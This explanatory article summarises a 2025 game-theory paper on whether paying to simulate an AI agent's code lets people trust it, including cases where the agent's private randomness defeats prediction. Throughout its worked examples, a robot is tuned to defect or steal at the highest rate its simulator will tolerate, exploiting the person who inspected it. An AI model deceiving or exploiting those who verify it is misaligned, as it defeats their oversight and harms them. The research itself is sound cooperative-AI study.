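# Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation (Kovařík, Sauerberg, Hammond and Conitzer, AAMAS 2025)

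## Paying to predict an AI agent before trusting it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. One recent line of work considers what happens when someone can pay to predict an AI agent's behaviour before deciding whether to deal with it. Such prediction can make trust possible between parties who would otherwise have no reason to trust each other. If the agent has private randomness, however, the prediction reveals only how likely each action is. Prediction then fails to make trust possible in the simplest game of trust, but it still does so in some richer games, where trust comes in degrees, where the parties must coordinate as well as trust, or where the agent needs some privacy.

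Vojtěch Kovařík of the Czech Technical University, Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas, Lewis Hammond of Oxford and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon proved these results in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2025). They posted the paper on arXiv in October 2024 and presented it in Detroit in May 2025 at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. The work belongs to cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines this field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?* also includes work on the risks that arise when advanced AI systems interact with one another.

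An AI agent may be easier to predict than a person because its source code determines what it does. Someone who has the code can analyse it or run a copy in a simulated environment. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of charitable funds run by AI systems whose code is public because donors demand transparency. Kovařík and colleagues call any such prediction "simulation" and assume that it takes effort and so has a fixed positive cost. They concentrate on cases where this cost is low. An owner who wants others to trust their agent has reason to make it easy to analyse, and might even pay part of the cost. The owner probably wouldn't pay all of it, because a fully subsidised analyst would be tempted to skimp on the work and keep the money.

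### The trust game

The paper's central example has two players. Bob does not act in person but sends an AI agent, which the paper calls a robot, though it need not have a body. The robot offers Alice an investment: if she lends $100,000, it can make a profit of $40,000. Alice can trust the robot or walk out. The robot can cooperate, which means splitting the profit equally, or defect, which means stealing the loan. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the outcomes are these:

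| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A pure strategy is a single action, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The payoff from a mixed strategy is the average over those random choices. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

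In every Nash equilibrium of this game, Alice walks out. If she trusted the robot even occasionally, Bob's best response would be to make it always defect, since defection earns him 100 when she trusts and cooperation earns him 20, and his choice makes no difference when she walks out. But Alice would lose 100 by trusting a robot that always defects, so she walks out and both get 0. Bob's strategy can vary as long as the robot defects often enough to keep her away. If it defects with probability *d*, trusting earns Alice 20(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, or 20 − 120*d*, which is positive when *d* is below one sixth. Any defection rate of one sixth or more therefore supports an equilibrium, and all these equilibria have the same outcome.

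Both players would rather have the 20 each that they get if Alice trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates. An outcome that is strictly better for both players is called a strict Pareto improvement, and the players can't reach this one only because Bob cannot make a believable promise. Game theorists study believable promises with a model named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other sees the commitment and best-responds. Alice would trust the robot if Bob could commit it to cooperating and leave if he committed it to defecting, so he would commit it to cooperating out of self-interest.

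People often do better than this analysis predicts. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar game in which one player hands over money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. They note that in experiments, people generally give in both roles. Players may worry about meeting their partner again, or feel that keeping everything is wrong. The payoffs in the table include neither motive, and a robot designed to maximise Bob's earnings would have neither unless someone built them in. Simulation can produce cooperation without relying on these motives.

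### When simulation reveals the exact action

The idea of adding a paid prediction to the game comes from an earlier paper. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, gave Alice one extra action: she pays the cost, learns exactly what the robot will do, and best-responds to it. The robot either does not learn that she has simulated it or cannot react to the fact. Their own example has slightly different payoffs and a cost of $7,000, but the method carries over directly to the table above. At a cost of 2 (that is, $2,000), the enlarged game looks like this:

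| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

If Alice simulates and finds a cooperative robot, she trusts it and nets 20 − 2 = 18. If she finds a defecting one, she walks out and loses the fee.

In any equilibrium where Alice simulates, both players must be uncertain about what the other will do. If Alice always simulated and Bob always cooperated, Alice would learn nothing from the simulation and could raise her payoff from 18 to 20 by trusting Bob without it. Bob could then raise his payoff from 20 to 100 by sending a robot that defects, which would give Alice a reason to simulate again.

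A player will mix between two actions only if both give the same expected payoff, and this determines the probabilities. A cooperating robot earns Bob 20 whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly. A defecting robot earns him 100 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates, so it earns 100*t* on average if she trusts blindly with probability *t*. The two are equal when 100*t* = 20, so Alice must trust blindly 20% of the time and simulate the other 80%.

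Bob's defection rate, *d*, must likewise make Alice indifferent between trusting him blindly and simulating him. Blind trust earns her 20 − 120*d*, as before, and simulating earns 20(1 − *d*) − 2, which is 18 − 20*d*. Setting the two equal gives 100*d* = 2, so Bob defects 2% of the time. Alice's payoff is then 20 − 2.4 = 17.6, which is better than the 0 she would get by walking out, and Bob's is 20. Both are far better off than in the game without simulation, and Alice gets only 2.4 less than she would if Bob could commit for free.

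The 2% is also how often Bob has to defect for simulation to be just worth its cost to Alice. If she knew the robot's action in advance, she would earn 19.6 on average, since she would collect 20 in 98% of cases and avoid the loss in the rest. Without that knowledge she can earn at most 17.6, so the information is worth exactly 2, which is the cost of simulating. Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023 that this equality holds in every equilibrium where the simulator simulates some of the time but not always.

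It follows that cheaper simulation does not lead Alice to simulate more, which is perhaps the least intuitive result of the 2023 paper. Her 80% came from Bob's payoffs of 20, 100 and 0, and the cost appears in none of them. What changes is the defection rate, which equals the cost divided by 100:

| Cost of simulating | Robot defects | Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
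| 10 | 10% | 80% | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 80% | 19.4 | 20 |

Alice gets the whole benefit of a lower fee, and she gains more than she saves on fees. When the fee falls from 10 to 2, for instance, her payoff rises by 9.6. She pays the fee four times in five, so she saves 6.4 on average, and the other 3.2 comes from Bob defecting less often. The arrangement no longer works if the fee is above about 16.7, because Bob would have to defect more than one time in six to make checking worthwhile, and at that rate Alice prefers to leave.

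The old equilibrium still exists, however. Simulating lets Alice gain 20 when Bob's robot would cooperate, but if it cooperates less than 10% of the time, her expected gain is below the simulation's cost of 2. She therefore walks out without checking, and Bob has no reason to change because he earns 0 whatever he does. Simulation makes a good outcome possible in the trust game, but it does not guarantee that players stuck in the bad one will leave it.

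### Results for other games

Kovařík and colleagues defined a generalised trust game as one in which letting Bob commit credibly to a single action would make both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium. They proved that when the cost of simulation is low enough, adding simulation to such a game always creates an equilibrium that is a strict Pareto improvement on every equilibrium of the original. As in the worked example, Bob mostly plays the action he would have committed to and occasionally a tempting deviation, while Alice mixes between simulating and playing her best response to the commitment. As the cost falls towards zero, the deviation becomes proportionally rarer and the outcome approaches what commitment would have achieved.

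The theorem assumes that if two of Alice's actions are equally good replies to something Bob does, Bob doesn't care which she picks. This is a mild restriction, since it holds in the trust game and in any game with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without coincidental ties. The definition of a generalised trust game is more restrictive, because it includes only games in which a lack of trust in Bob is the sole obstacle.

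Outside that class, the effects vary. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10. Bob pays Alice 1 if the numbers match, and she pays him 1 if they differ. Without simulation, Bob picks at random and Alice loses nine times in ten, but simulation lets her match his number whenever she likes. Prediction can't make both players better off in this game, and Bob would try to make his robot hard to predict.

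The option to simulate can even hurt the player who has it. The 2023 paper describes a "commitment game" in which Bob chooses between left and right, and left is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice knows this, so without simulation the only equilibrium gives her 2 and Bob 1. If Bob could commit to right, Alice's best reply would give her 1 and him 2. When simulating lowers her payoff only slightly, Bob can come close to this commitment, because there is a new equilibrium in which he almost always plays right, Alice simulates half the time, and she gets slightly less than 1. Alice doesn't have to simulate, but Bob's knowledge that she might changes what he can credibly do. The original equilibrium still exists, so whether Alice loses depends on which of the two the players reach.

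Simulation can also leave both players worse off, such as when cooperation depends on Bob's ability to keep a secret. In another of the paper's examples, both players do best when the price of simulation is intermediate, because either can refuse to play, and the game is unfair to Alice if she never simulates and unfair to Bob if she always does.

There is no simple rule for telling when simulation helps and when it harms. Kovařík and colleagues proved that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one is co-NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for all games. But when payoffs are generic and simulation takes few resources, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. A designer could therefore check a particular game of this kind before opening an agent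 to inspection.

All of this depends on the 2023 model's strong assumption that simulation predicts the result of the robot's random choices as well as the rule by which it makes them. Under this assumption, it doesn't matter whether Bob tosses a weighted coin at home and sends a robot fixed to cooperate or to defect, or sends a robot that tosses the coin when it acts. Simulation would show Alice the robot's final action in either case. Kovařík and colleagues listed the assumption as a subject for future work and thought that most of their results might hold without it.

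The 2025 paper drops the assumption that simulating the robot reveals exactly what it will do. The robot may use a source of randomness that no simulation can reproduce, such as a physical random number generator, in which case Alice learns only the probabilities of its actions. If the robot defects 2% of the time, she sees the same 2% probability in every simulation, and that risk is too small to make her walk out.

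## When private randomness defeats prediction

Private randomness changes each player's payoff from simulation. When Alice pays 2 to simulate the robot that defects 2% of the time, she earns 17.6 on average if she can foresee each theft, but only 15.6 if she learns just the probabilities and so trusts it every time. Bob's payoff rises from 19.6 to 21.6 in the second case because the robot's thefts succeed.

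### Two kinds of simulation

Kovařík and colleagues define both kinds of simulation by adding one action for Alice to a base game, which is the interaction without simulation. They also change what Bob chooses. He no longer picks an action but a robot, and there is one robot for every mixed strategy in the base game. If Alice doesn't simulate, the payoffs are those of the base game, averaged over the robot's random choices. If she does, they depend on what the simulation reveals:

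- Under mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns the robot's probabilities. She gets the highest average payoff that any one action earns against them, minus the fee. Bob gets his own average payoff when she plays that action.
- Under pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns which action the robot will draw. She gets her best-reply payoff to each possible action, averaged using the robot's probabilities, minus the fee. Bob gets his average payoff from the same replies.

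In mixed-strategy simulation, we average over the robot's actions before Alice picks her reply, while in pure-strategy simulation we average afterwards. If several replies are equally good for Alice, she picks the one that Bob likes best. Kovařík and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, since she might prefer to punish him, but they argue that Bob could generally avoid this problem by adjusting the robot's probabilities slightly. They call a Nash equilibrium a simulation equilibrium if Alice simulates with positive probability.

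Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters where the randomness comes from. Bob could send Uniform-bot, a robot that uses its own source of random numbers to pick among the three actions with equal probability. Or he could roll a die at home and send Rock-bot, Paper-bot or Scissors-bot, each of which can play only one action. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice wins every time in either case. With mixed-strategy simulation, she still beats the three simple robots every time, but she learns only that Uniform-bot plays each action with a probability of one third, which doesn't help her choose her own action.

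How often Bob plays each action overall therefore no longer fully describes his strategy. If he sends Uniform-bot 30% of the time and Rock-bot 70%, rock comes up 80% of the time. But when Alice simulates the robot, she finds either that it always plays rock or that it plays all three actions with equal probability.

### How trust collapses

Private randomness protects Bob from losing in rock-paper-scissors, but it loses him the deal in the trust game. With pure-strategy simulation at a fee of 2, the trust game had a good equilibrium in which Alice often simulated and Bob's robot nearly always cooperated. With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob has a reason to make the robot slightly less likely to cooperate, and then to lower that probability again.

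Suppose Alice simulates and Bob's robot always cooperates, so he earns 20. If he instead sent a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice would discover the 1% risk but still trust the robot, because doing so would earn her 18.8 on average. Bob would then earn 20.8 on average. More generally, trusting a robot that cooperates with probability *p* earns Alice 120*p* − 100 and Bob 100 − 80*p*, so Bob gains at Alice's expense by lowering *p*, as long as she still trusts the robot.

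When Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already paid the simulation fee of 2 and can't get it back, so only the payoff from that point on matters to her. Bob can therefore lower the rate to 100/120, or about 83.3% (Kovařík and colleagues print 83.5%), where trusting earns her 0 and him 33.3. He doesn't need to stop at 85% (102/120), where trusting would earn back her fee. Counting the fee, she ends up 2 worse off than if she had walked out at the start.

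Bob's other serious option is a robot that always defects, which pays off if Alice trusts blindly often enough. Adding the fully cooperative robot for comparison gives this table, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Robot always cooperates | Robot cooperates 83.3% of the time | Robot always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | 0, 33.3 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
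| Alice simulates | 18, 20 | −2, 33.3 | −2, 0 |

If Alice ever trusts or simulates, Bob earns more from the 83.3% robot than from the fully cooperative one, so he won't send a fully cooperative robot. Against either of the other robots, Alice loses 2 by simulating and nothing by walking out. She therefore never simulates, and the players are back in the original game, where she walks out and both get 0.

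Lowering the fee doesn't help. Even if simulation were free, Alice would get 0, while Bob could earn 33.3, the same as a Stackelberg leader who could commit to a mixed strategy. Because this commitment gives Bob all the gains from the deal, Alice would lose the whole fee by simulating, so she won't pay even a small one.

Under pure-strategy simulation, Bob would not be tempted in this way. The 83.3% robot would earn him only 16.7 when Alice simulated, because she would avoid every theft, whereas an honest robot would earn him 20. So Bob would benefit if he could prove that his robot had no private source of randomness. Each robot would then have only one possible action, both kinds of simulation would reveal it, and the good equilibrium would return.

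### Old equilibria survive

Mixed-strategy simulation creates better equilibria in some other games, but it never removes the worse ones. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium when Alice can pay for mixed-strategy simulation. In such an equilibrium, she is already playing a best reply to the probabilities in Bob's robot. If he always sends the same robot, she would learn only those probabilities by simulating it, so she would be paying for information she can't use.

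Pure-strategy simulation, by contrast, can remove equilibria. Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023 that an equilibrium of the base game survives only if the fee is at least as large as Alice's gain from knowing Bob's exact action. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, this gain is 1, since she would win every round instead of breaking even. Random play by both players is therefore an equilibrium only if the fee is at least 1, whereas with mixed-strategy simulation it is an equilibrium at any fee.

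Because the old equilibria remain, the 2025 paper counts simulation as helpful if, for every sufficiently low fee, it adds an equilibrium that gives both players strictly more than any equilibrium of the base game. The paper largely sets aside whether the players would reach that equilibrium. Simulation can meet this standard and still add other equilibria that are worse than all the original ones.

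### When the robot can see Alice's move

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation fails in every finite two-player game that meets two conditions, so the collapse of trust does not depend on the trust game's particular payoffs. First, Bob's robot must observe exactly what Alice has done before it acts, so its strategy specifies a response to each of her possible moves. Second, its responses must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response to the same move would be strictly better for both players. The trust game qualifies even though its table has the players moving at the same time, because the robot's action matters only if Alice trusts it, and letting it wait for her decision therefore changes nothing.

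The proof relies on Alice's maxmin value, the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the robot does. In the trust game this is 0, which she gets by walking out. Suppose Alice simulates a robot and finds her best reply to it. Bob could replace that robot with one that responds to all her other moves in the way that is worst for her. This doesn't lower his payoff, even if she sometimes makes those moves without simulating, because among Pareto-optimal responses the worst for Alice is the best for Bob.

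Because her alternatives are now so bad, Bob can also make the robot less generous when she chooses her best move. He gains from doing so until that move gives her only her maxmin value. Simulating then gives her that value minus the fee. She can get the full value without simulating, so she never simulates in equilibrium if the fee is positive.

Suppose, for example, that Alice could lend either the full $100,000 or half of it, with all the payoffs halved for the smaller loan. If the robot can see the amount, Bob can have it steal every half loan and cooperate on five out of six full ones. Alice then gains nothing from the extra option and again does no better than walking out.

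In their abstract, Kovařík and colleagues leave out both conditions and write that mixed-strategy simulation is no use whenever "the simulatee's action can depend on that of the simulator". The theorem is narrower and does not cover a robot that gets only a rough hint of Alice's move or can't tell some of her moves apart. Simulation can help if she can partially trust the robot without its knowing. The proof also depends on the responses being Pareto-optimal, because if the harshest response to some move also hurt Bob, he would have a reason to avoid that response whenever Alice might make that move.

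### Can a designer tell whether simulation will help?

Although Bob can choose among infinitely many robots, Kovařík and colleagues prove that analysing a game only ever requires considering a finite number of them. In the trust game, if Alice simulates, she trusts any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time and walks out on any other. Her reply is constant within each of these two ranges, so the payoffs there change linearly with the cooperation rate. Bob can therefore do at least as well by randomising between robots at the two ends of a range as by sending one from the middle. The ends are 0%, 83.3% and 100%, the cooperation rates of the three robots in the table.

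When the robot has more than two actions, the ranges become many-sided regions, and only the robots at their corners matter. The resulting finite game is at most exponentially larger than the original. A computer can solve it, but doing so could take far too long to be useful.

A designer may only want to know whether allowing simulation would add a better equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues prove that even this question is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows of such a method, and most experts doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in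 *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that there is none at 96%.

The result holds whether "better" means better for both players, for Alice alone, for Bob alone, for the sum of their payoffs or for whichever player is worse off. To prove it, Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which answering the question would also solve an NP-hard problem called the balanced complete bipartite subgraph problem. The problem can be described with a group of buyers and a group of sellers, where a link joins each buyer and seller who are willing to trade. The task is to decide whether, for a given number *k*, there are *k* buyers who are each linked to the same *k* sellers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, turned this problem into a game to study how hard it is to find a leader's best commitment,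 and the 2025 proof adapts their construction.

In the adapted game, Alice names a buyer and Bob names a seller. Each player gets 1 if the buyer and seller are linked and 0 if they aren't. Either player can opt out instead, which gives that player 1 and the other −1, unless both opt out and get 0. Opting out is therefore better than playing on if there is any chance of naming an unlinked pair. A player can also guess the name the other will choose, and wins *k* from the other if right. If Bob names one seller more than 1/*k* of the time, Alice can earn more than 1 on average by guessing that seller, and Bob can do the same if Alice names one buyer that often.

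To avoid this, each player must spread their choices over at least *k* names, and every pair that could result must have a link. The players can therefore earn 1 each in equilibrium only if the required group of *k* buyers and *k* sellers exists. If it doesn't, both opt out and get 0.

The full construction adds two identical trust games. The players choose which of the three games to enter, and both get 0 if they choose different ones. Without simulation, the trust games are worth nothing because Bob's robot would defect. With simulation, Bob can choose a trust game at random and send a fully cooperative robot to it, while Alice simulates to learn which one he chose. Bob then gets 1 and Alice gets 1 minus the fee. Guessing would earn her only one half on average, so a low fee is worth paying.

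Bob can't make this robot slightly dishonest, as he did before, because these trust games have different payoffs. Alice gets 1 whether she trusts a cooperative robot or walks out on it, so even a tiny risk of defection makes her walk out. Bob loses 1 when she walks out on a cooperative robot. With no risk of defection, she is indifferent, and she trusts the robot only because, in the model, she breaks ties in Bob's favour.

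If the group of linked buyers and sellers exists, the players can earn 1 each without simulation, and simulation can't give either of them more. If it doesn't exist, simulation raises both payoffs from 0 to about 1. A fast way to tell whether simulation helps would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether the group exists. The paper's appendix states the reverse, that simulation helps when the group exists, but the claims it proves support the direction given here. Because "yes" to one question means "no" to the other, computer scientists who use a stricter definition of NP-hardness would call the problem co-NP-hard, like the corresponding problem for pure-strategy simulation.

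Cheap pure-strategy simulation is much easier to analyse when the payoffs contain no coincidental ties. Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023 that each player's equilibrium strategy then uses only one or two actions, which leaves few combinations to check. With mixed-strategy simulation, however, every equilibrium of the base game survives, so finding all the equilibria is at least as hard as it was without simulation.

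It is still an open problem how hard it is to find only the equilibria in which Alice simulates. The game in the hardness proof also has many tied payoffs, so the proof does not rule out a fast test for games without ties. Kovařík and colleagues look for classes of games in which they can predict simulation's effect, rather than seeking a general rule.

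## Three settings where prediction still helps

In the trust game, Bob could make his robot less honest until Alice gained nothing by dealing with it, because her only alternative was to walk out and get 0. Kovařík and colleagues found that simulation can still help both players if Alice has a better alternative, or if she needs to learn something besides how honest the robot is. They also found games in which both players benefit from the robot's private randomness, because it protects a secret that Alice would otherwise exploit.

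### Partial trust

Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially. In the paper's example, she does this by secretly registering her business in a jurisdiction with higher taxes and safer banks. Cooperation then earns each player only 10, but the robot can steal only 25. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partially.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
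| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice still walks out in every Nash equilibrium despite the new option. If she trusted the robot even partially, Bob would earn more by making it always defect.

With simulation, the option limits how dishonest Bob can afford to make the robot. If it cooperates with probability *p*, full trust earns Alice 120*p* − 100 on average and partial trust earns her 35*p* − 25. The two are equal when 85*p* = 75, so *p* is 15/17, or about 88.2%. (The paper prints the fraction as (100 − 25)/(20 − 10), which is 7.5; the denominator should be the sum of the two differences, 75 + 10.)

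If Bob goes below 15/17, Alice switches to partial trust and his payoff drops from 29.4 to 11.8. He could keep lowering the rate to 5/7 (71.4%), where partial trust earns her nothing, but even there he would get only 14.3. So if he expects her to simulate, he stops at 15/17, which leaves her 5.9 before the fee.

That profit alone does not make simulation worthwhile. If Bob always sent the 88.2% robot, Alice could earn the same 5.9 by trusting it partially without paying to simulate it. But if she always did that, Bob would send a robot that always defects and take the 25. As in the earlier examples, both players must therefore mix. With a simulation fee of 2, the relevant payoffs are:

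| | Robot cooperates 88.2% of the time | Robot cooperates 71.4% of the time | Robot always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 5.9, 29.4 | −14.3, 42.9 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 5.9, 11.8 | 0, 14.3 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 3.9, 29.4 | −2, 14.3 | −2, 0 |

If Alice simulates the 88.2% robot instead of trusting partially, she pays the fee and gains nothing, because full and partial trust are equally good replies to that robot. Simulating the robot that always defects saves her from losing 25. Her expected saving equals the fee of 2 when Bob sends the defecting robot 2/25 of the time, or 8%, and the 88.2% robot the other 92%.

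Alice simulates with probability *s* and otherwise trusts partially. The robot that always defects earns Bob 25(1 − *s*), and the 88.2% robot earns him 29.4*s* + 11.8(1 − *s*). These amounts are equal when *s* is 9/29, or about 31%.

Alice's average payoff is then 0.92 × 5.88 − 0.08 × 25, or about 3.4, and Bob's is about 17.2. Both do better than the 0 they get when Alice walks out. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If Alice trusted fully without simulating, she would lose about 2.6 on average, and Bob would get only 14.3 from the 71.4% robot.

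As in the games with pure-strategy simulation, the fee affects Bob's behaviour but not how often Alice simulates. At a fee of *c*, he sends the defecting robot with probability *c*/25, and her payoff is (100 − 21*c*)/17. Her payoff is 5.3 at a fee of 0.5 and 0.9 at a fee of 4. It reaches 0 at a fee of about 4.76, above which she would rather walk out. At any fee below that, Bob gets 17.2. Even as the fee approaches zero, he does not get the 29.4 he could earn by committing publicly to the 88.2% robot, because Alice still trusts him only partially most of the time.

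With pure-strategy simulation, the players wouldn't need the partial-trust option, because the good equilibrium of the original trust game would still exist. It would give Alice 17.6 and Bob 20 when the fee is 2. Private randomness therefore hurts Bob as well as Alice, although he is the one who can use it to cheat.

#### When partial trust is enough

Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to games with any number of trust levels. Walking out gives both players 0. At every level of trust, both players gain if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Bob gains even more and Alice loses. More trust increases both players' gains from cooperation, as well as Bob's gain and Alice's loss from defection. The definition of these games also rules out certain ties. If simulation reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount and two further conditions hold, it adds an equilibrium that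 is better for both players than any original one.

One condition is that some lesser level of trust has a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. In the example, partial trust lets Alice gain 10 at the risk of losing 25, a ratio of 0.4, while full trust lets her gain 20 at the risk of losing 100, a ratio of 0.2. A level with no better ratio than full trust is useless, because she can do at least as well by randomising between full trust and walking out. Lending half the money would halve both her gain and her risk, which is no better on average than tossing a coin to decide whether to lend it all. A smaller loan would therefore not restore trust even if the robot couldn't see its size. The safer banks help because they reduce the possible loss proportionally more than the profit.

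The other condition is that Bob must gain enough from full trust compared with the other outcomes. Otherwise he would prefer a less honest robot that Alice would trust only partially. In the example, Bob has to get more than about 17.6 from the 88.2% robot when Alice trusts it fully, and he gets 29.4. If there are several useful levels of trust, Alice uses the second-highest when she doesn't simulate.

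The robot must also be unable to see how much Alice trusts it. If it could, Bob would make it defect whenever she trusted it only partially, and trust would collapse as in the theorem about robots that observe Alice's move. So Bob has a reason to build a robot that can't detect her precautions.

### Trust with coordination

Simulation can also help when Alice and Bob have to agree on where to deal as well as whether to trust each other. Kovařík and colleagues give an abstract example that we can picture as a choice between two markets. Each player picks a market or opts out, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are as follows:

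- If they pick different markets, both get 0.
- A player who opts out gets 1, and a player who goes to a market alone gets 0.
- If they meet, they play a trust game. Cooperation earns each of them 20, while defection costs Alice 99 and earns Bob 40. If Alice walks out, Bob loses 99, while she gets 10 in one market and 9 in the other.

Without simulation, Bob's robot would defect whenever the players met, so Alice would walk out and he would lose 99. Bob therefore opts out, Alice does too, and each gets 1.

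If Alice simulates the robot, she learns which market it will go to and how often it will cooperate there. Bob can still lower the cooperation rate *p* until she is indifferent between trusting the robot and walking out. Trusting it gives her 119*p* − 99 on average, so where walking out gives her 10, Bob can lower *p* to 109/119, or 91.6%, and get 21.68. Where walking out gives her 9, he can lower *p* to 108/119, or 90.8%, and get 21.85. Alice therefore prefers the first market and Bob prefers the second, though only slightly.

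In both markets, Bob takes all the gains from trust, as he did in the original trust game. But Alice still gets 10 or 9 if they meet, far more than the 1 she gets by opting out, so she can afford to pay a small fee to make sure they meet.

She will pay it only if she doesn't already know where he is going. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues construct, Bob usually sends his robot to Alice's favourite market but sometimes sends it to his own. Alice either simulates or goes straight to her favourite market and trusts the robot there. At a fee of 0.9, Bob must choose his own favourite 10% of the time:

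- If Alice doesn't simulate, she meets him 90% of the time and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- If she simulates, she always meets him and gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 = 9.

Alice's simulation rate must make Bob indifferent too. He always gets 21.68 at her favourite market, because she goes there whether or not she simulates. At his own favourite, he gets 21.85 if she simulates and 0 if she doesn't. She must simulate with probability 21.68/21.85, or about 99.2% (exactly 129/130). Bob's average payoff is about 21.7, and both players do much better than the 1 each they get without simulation.

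The paper's appendix gives a different simulation rate, 129/259 (just under 50%), because it mistakenly sets the odds of simulating, rather than the probability, equal to the ratio of Bob's payoffs in the two markets. At that rate, Bob would earn only about 10.9 at his favourite market, so he would never go there.

The theorem still holds after this correction. The proof also has to show that Bob can't gain by sending a robot to Alice's favourite market that always defects. At the corrected rate, Alice would almost always detect it and walk out, so Bob would lose about 97.9 on average. The correction makes this deviation easier to rule out in this example, because Alice simulates about twice as often as she would at the appendix's rate.

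In general, Kovařík and colleagues require that no single market be best for both players once Bob has chosen his most profitable cooperation rates. If both preferred the same market, Bob would have no reason to go anywhere else, and this way of giving Alice something to learn would fail. Bob's payoff when Alice walks out must also be low enough to deter him from sending a robot that always defects. Finally, the equilibrium requires Alice to trust the robot when she is indifferent between trusting it and walking out. This matters to Bob because he loses 99 if she walks out.

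#### A fragile equilibrium

Kovařík and colleagues note that this equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that small departures from it can grow rather than shrink. If Bob went to his own favourite market slightly too often, Alice would do better by always simulating. But he could then count on meeting her wherever he went, so he would do better by always going to his favourite. Once he did that, Alice would learn nothing new from simulating and would stop. Bob's robot could then defect without being caught, and the players would end up opting out again.

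The paper contrasts this with the partial-trust game, where Alice also simulates more if Bob sends the defecting robot too often. The extra simulation makes defection less profitable in that game, which gives Bob a reason to cut back. In the market game, more simulation makes his deviation more profitable, so the good outcome looks harder to maintain, even though its payoffs are higher.

#### Coordination without a trust problem

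Simulation helps less when players only need to coordinate. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob trying to meet at a café in Paris. Suppose there are two cafés. Meeting at Alice's favourite gives her 2 and Bob 1, meeting at Bob's favourite gives her 1 and him 2, and missing each other gives both 0. The players can settle on either café. In another equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time, so they often miss each other and their average payoff is only 2/3 each.

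With a simulation fee of 0.1, there is a new equilibrium in which Bob goes to Alice's favourite 90% of the time and to his own 10%. Alice simulates half the time and otherwise goes straight to her favourite. On average, she gets 1.8 and he gets 1. Both do better than if they chose at random. Compared with always meeting at Alice's favourite, Bob does no better and Alice does worse.

The 2025 paper proves a similar result for coordination games in general. When the simulation cost is low enough, there is always an equilibrium in which Alice simulates, and every such equilibrium gives both players more than the one in which they randomise over all the meeting places. But Alice always gets less than she would at her favourite place, and Bob gets less than he would at his, unless several places tie as his favourite. Simulation therefore helps the players avoid only the worst outcomes, and even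 that isn't guaranteed, because the equilibrium with frequent missed meetings remains, as does every other equilibrium of the base game.

### Privacy

In the trust games, both players would be better off if simulation revealed exactly what the robot would do. But exact prediction would make both worse off if Bob has a secret that Alice could use against him. In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues illustrated this with a joint start-up whose profits Bob keeps in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice can predict the password, she can steal the money, so Bob refuses to join the start-up.

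The 2025 paper uses a simpler version with three possible passwords and a penalty for guessing wrong. A deal pays each player 100, and both get 0 if Bob refuses it. After the deal, Alice may guess the password. If she is right, she takes Bob's 100 and gains another 1 from feeling smug, while Bob loses another 1 from feeling sad. If she is wrong, she pays a penalty of 202 and Bob keeps his 100.

If Bob's robot picks the password at random, Alice has a one-third chance of gaining 101 by guessing and a two-thirds chance of losing 202. She would lose 101 on average, so she doesn't guess. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't change this, because she learns only that each password has a probability of one third. Bob can safely accept the deal, and both get 100.

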